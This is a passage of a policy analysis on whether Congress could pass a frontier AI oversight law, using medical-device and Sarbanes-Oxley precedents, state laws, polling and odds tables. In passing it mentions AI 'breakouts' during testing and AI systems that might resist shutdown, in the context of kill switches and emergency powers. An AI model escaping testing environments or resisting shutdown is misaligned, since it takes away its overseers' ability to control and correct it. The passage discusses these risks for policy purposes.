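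By then Congress had much of what it needed for a law. In 1970 a government study group led by the cardiologist Theodore Cooper had linked medical devices to about 10,000 injuries and 731 deaths over ten years. It recommended sorting devices by risk and regulating the riskiest most strictly. The Senate passed a device bill in early 1974, before Robins stopped sales, and passed another in April 1975. The House followed in March 1976, and President Ford signed the Medical Device Amendments on May 28.

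The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 created three classes of device and required FDA approval before sale for many in the highest class. The law also let companies sell many new devices without that full review if they were "substantially equivalent" to ones already on the market. An AI licensing law could easily end up with a similar exemption, requiring a developer to show only that its new model was much like its last one.

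#### Enron, WorldCom and auditing

The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after using complicated partnerships to hide its debts. In April 2002 the House passed a fairly mild accounting bill from Michael Oxley, an Ohio Republican, by 334 to 90. Paul Sarbanes, the Maryland Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, held ten hearings and wrote a stronger one. The committee approved it 17 to 4 on June 18.

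A week later the telephone company WorldCom admitted that it had wrongly recorded $3.8 billion of ordinary expenses as investments. The Senate passed Sarbanes's bill 97 to 0 on July 15. Both chambers approved a final version on July 25, and President George W. Bush signed it on July 30, 35 days after WorldCom's announcement.

The Sarbanes–Oxley Act created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies, restricted the other services those auditors could sell to their clients, and required chief executives to certify their companies' financial reports. Party control was also divided when the act passed, with Democrats running the Senate and Republicans holding the House and the White House.

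The Enron scandal alone had led only to a milder House bill and a Senate bill with an uncertain future. A committee had already settled most of the Senate bill's text when WorldCom made its announcement, so senators could respond by voting for it. A crisis can also help a bad draft pass. The law professor Roberta Romano later argued that Congress had rushed several old corporate governance proposals into the Sarbanes-Oxley Act without good evidence that they worked.

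#### Would it work the same way for AI?

Members of Congress have drafted many frontier AI bills, but no committee has approved any of the current ones. If a serious incident happened in February 2027, Congress would still be arguing about who should test models, whereas by that autumn a committee might already have a bill ready for the floor. Sponsors who expect an incident should push for a markup now, even if they don't yet have the votes to pass their bills.

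The new majority can also hold hearings to build a record, as Sarbanes did. In October, senior Democrats including Zoe Lofgren of California, who wants to chair the House Science Committee, asked five AI companies to report cases in which their tools had acted in unintended ways. From January, Democratic chairs can subpoena such information.

The comparison with AI is weaker in other ways. The FDA and the Securities and Exchange Commission already had staff who regulated the industries involved, while Congress would have to build much of that expertise for frontier AI. Ford and Bush were willing to sign the bills. Bush also faced a falling stock market and midterm elections within months, but Trump faces no more midterms and can't run again.

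Congress might also act too slowly. It took 23 months after Dalkon Shield sales ended to enact a law, even though the Senate had passed a bill before sales stopped. Developers could release several new generations of AI models in that time, and a law written around one incident might not fit the next.

The type of incident that prompted a law would probably shape it. The Dalkon Shield injured people after it was already on sale, which made approval before sale an obvious remedy. Enron and WorldCom had published false accounts, so Congress tightened auditing rules. The AI breakouts happened during testing, so they point toward incident reports and safer test environments. If a released model helped someone kill hundreds of people, the argument for government approval before release would be much stronger.

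### Pressure from state laws

State laws could help a federal law pass by showing that the duties are workable. If the state laws differ enough, they also give companies a reason to ask Congress for a single rule.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. Developers that already have to report incidents to a state can't easily argue that such reporting is impossible.

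The second effect is weaker so far, because a company can meet the shorter deadline in both states. But the burden could grow quickly if states start requiring audits or specific safeguards. On September 18, 2026, Newsom ordered California agencies to speed up work on a state law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies and for "kill switches". If New York required a different kind of auditor or shutdown system, developers might have to do the same work twice.

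Newsom and Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro have acknowledged that states can't handle AI alone. "Washington, D.C. needs to do its job," Newsom said. As possible presidential candidates, they also have an incentive to show they are doing more than Trump, so state activity will probably continue whatever Congress does.

Medical devices are an encouraging precedent for a federal law. California began requiring approval for some devices in 1970, and other states passed their own rules before Congress acted. The record on consumer privacy is discouraging. California passed a broad privacy law in 2018, and about 20 states had such laws by the end of 2025, but Congress still had not passed a national one. A patchwork of state laws can last for years if companies adapt to it and lawmakers can't agree on a replacement.

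### A preemption bargain

Preempting some state laws in exchange for federal duties could win votes from Republicans who would not support new duties alone, and it would offer Trump something he has repeatedly asked for.

The White House has shown that it is willing to bargain. In June 2026 it was negotiating to block state AI laws in exchange for the Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act on digital imitations of people, and federal age verification. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) reported the talks and the objections of free speech groups. None of these measures would do much about frontier models, so Democrats would have to persuade the White House to accept different ones.

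They also have less reason to make the trade than they did in June. Their new majority can stop any preemption bill, and Trahan's latest version of the FRONTIER Act would leave stricter state laws in place.

The device law offers a possible compromise. It blocked state requirements that differed from or added to federal ones, but let the FDA exempt some stricter state rules. An AI law could similarly replace state rules on audits and incident reports while letting a federal agency approve exceptions. But Democrats might refuse to give Trump's Commerce Department that power, and companies would dislike not knowing which exceptions it would grant. An end date for preemption, like the three-year limit in the June draft, might be easier to accept.

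In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expected that the midterms wouldn't end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard. The two could coexist if Congress passed minimum duties and left the dispute over stricter state laws for later.

### Support from AI companies

Company support makes an oversight law easier to defend, because opponents can't as easily claim it would destroy the industry. By September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk had called for more government oversight. Altman also promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have.

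This didn't persuade Trump or House leaders. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) said the companies' warnings were running into "political intransigence in Washington". Some of Trump's allies dismissed the warnings as self-serving. On the day of the White House accord, Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

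The accord could help or hurt the chances of a federal law. A company that has publicly agreed to outside reviews would find it awkward to oppose a law requiring them. It might prefer a law, since that would also bind competitors that had not signed the accord. But as long as the companies seem to be keeping their promises, opponents can say that a law is unnecessary. A serious broken promise would probably help the law's sponsors more than another statement of support from a chief executive.

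General support for oversight means little while OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about whether the government could block a model, so sponsors should ask companies to endorse particular sections of a bill, including the penalties.

### Public opinion

Large majorities favor regulating AI, though the size of the majority and the preferred regulator depend on the question. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, 86 percent of adults supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 percent opposed it. This result is more convincing than most because the question mentioned a downside.

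A Harvard/Harris poll found that 74 percent of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, according to MediaPost's *Poll* (2026). Support for an agency was lower when people could choose among several regulators. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people to pick the three they trusted most, and 48 percent chose independent experts, a third chose a new federal agency similar to the FDA, and 21 percent chose AI companies. The public would therefore probably accept audits by outside experts more readily than a new licensing agency.

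Republican leaders are more of an obstacle to a federal frontier AI law than Republican voters are. In the same October survey, 61 percent of Republicans and 74 percent of Democrats wanted more regulation. The October Reuters/Ipsos poll also found that 61 percent of Republican voters favored stricter rules.

But most voters care more about other issues. Only 21 percent of respondents in Navigator's survey put AI among the five issues that Trump and Congress should focus on, compared with 61 percent for inflation and the cost of living. The AI figure had tripled since December 2025, so it could keep rising.

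Neither party has much of an advantage on AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a September poll in which 23 percent of adults trusted Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. Trump's approval on AI was 31 percent. That might worry Republicans in close races, but they would have more reason to worry if voters thought the Democrats had a better plan.

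A proposal can fail in the Senate despite broad public support. In April 2013, four months after the Sandy Hook school shooting, 54 senators voted to advance a proposal to expand background checks for gun buyers. Polls put support for such checks at around 90 percent and the text was already written, but the proposal needed 60 votes, and a determined minority blocked it. AI regulation has a better chance than gun control in one respect, because opposition to it is not yet part of most Republican voters' identity.

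### A must-pass bill

Congress could get a frontier AI law past two obstacles, limited floor time and a presidential veto, by attaching it to a large must-pass bill. House Democrats plan to start with healthcare and the Iran war, according to ABC News' *House Democrats will start their majority focused on boosting healthcare* (2026). Schumer has named the effect of data centers on energy costs as one of his priorities. A standalone frontier AI bill may therefore have to wait months for a vote.

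Attaching a frontier AI law to the defense bill would also make a veto harder, because Trump would have to reject the whole bill. He vetoed a defense bill in December 2020, partly because Congress had refused to repeal Section 230's liability shield for websites. Congress overrode the veto 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate.

That precedent is of limited help because members were voting to save a defense bill, and negotiators could drop an AI section before the vote, as they dropped the GAIN AI Act. The Medical Device Amendments and Sarbanes–Oxley both passed as separate bills, so a must-pass bill isn't essential when support is strong enough. A must-pass bill would help most with a modest AI bill that had cleared a committee and that Trump disliked but didn't care enough to fight. The first realistic opportunity would be the fiscal 2028 defense bill, probably in December 2027.

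### Reporting, audits and the power to stop a release

On November 7, after the election, AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), which carried a Reuters report, said that any AI legislation would face "steep odds" while Trump was president. It also quoted Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, who thought the chance of legislation was "much higher than people anticipate". Mills gave no percentage, but said a crisis could build enough support to overcome Trump's opposition.

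The chances differ a lot between types of duty:

| Duty | What helps | What stands in the way | Rough chance of enactment by January 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and outside audits | State laws, company promises and public trust in independent experts | Trump's resistance to mandatory rules; the dispute over state laws | 35 percent |
| Emergency power to stop a dangerous model | The breakouts; interest from some senators in both parties | Fear of political misuse; disagreement over who decides | 20 percent |
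| A license before every release | The device law, if a released model causes many deaths | Company opposition, lack of government testers, the veto | 5 percent |

These percentages are guesses, and a major incident would change all of them. They assume that Congress passes binding duties for private developers. A milder bill, such as the Stop Rogue AI Act from Republican Mike Lawler of New York and Democrat Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, has better odds. It would direct the government's standards institute to write standards and guidelines for identifying and monitoring AI agents. Trump could sign a bill like that without reversing his position.

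Emergency powers are harder to rank among the likely provisions. The Senate talks included a power to block some unsafe models, so the idea has Republican interest. But some supporters of mandatory rules doubt it. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates, who favored required monitoring, argued that the debate over kill switches showed how "nontechnical" some participants were, because AI systems could not yet take over computers and resist being shut down. If a developer struggled to stop its own model, that would answer his objection and might move emergency powers ahead of audits.
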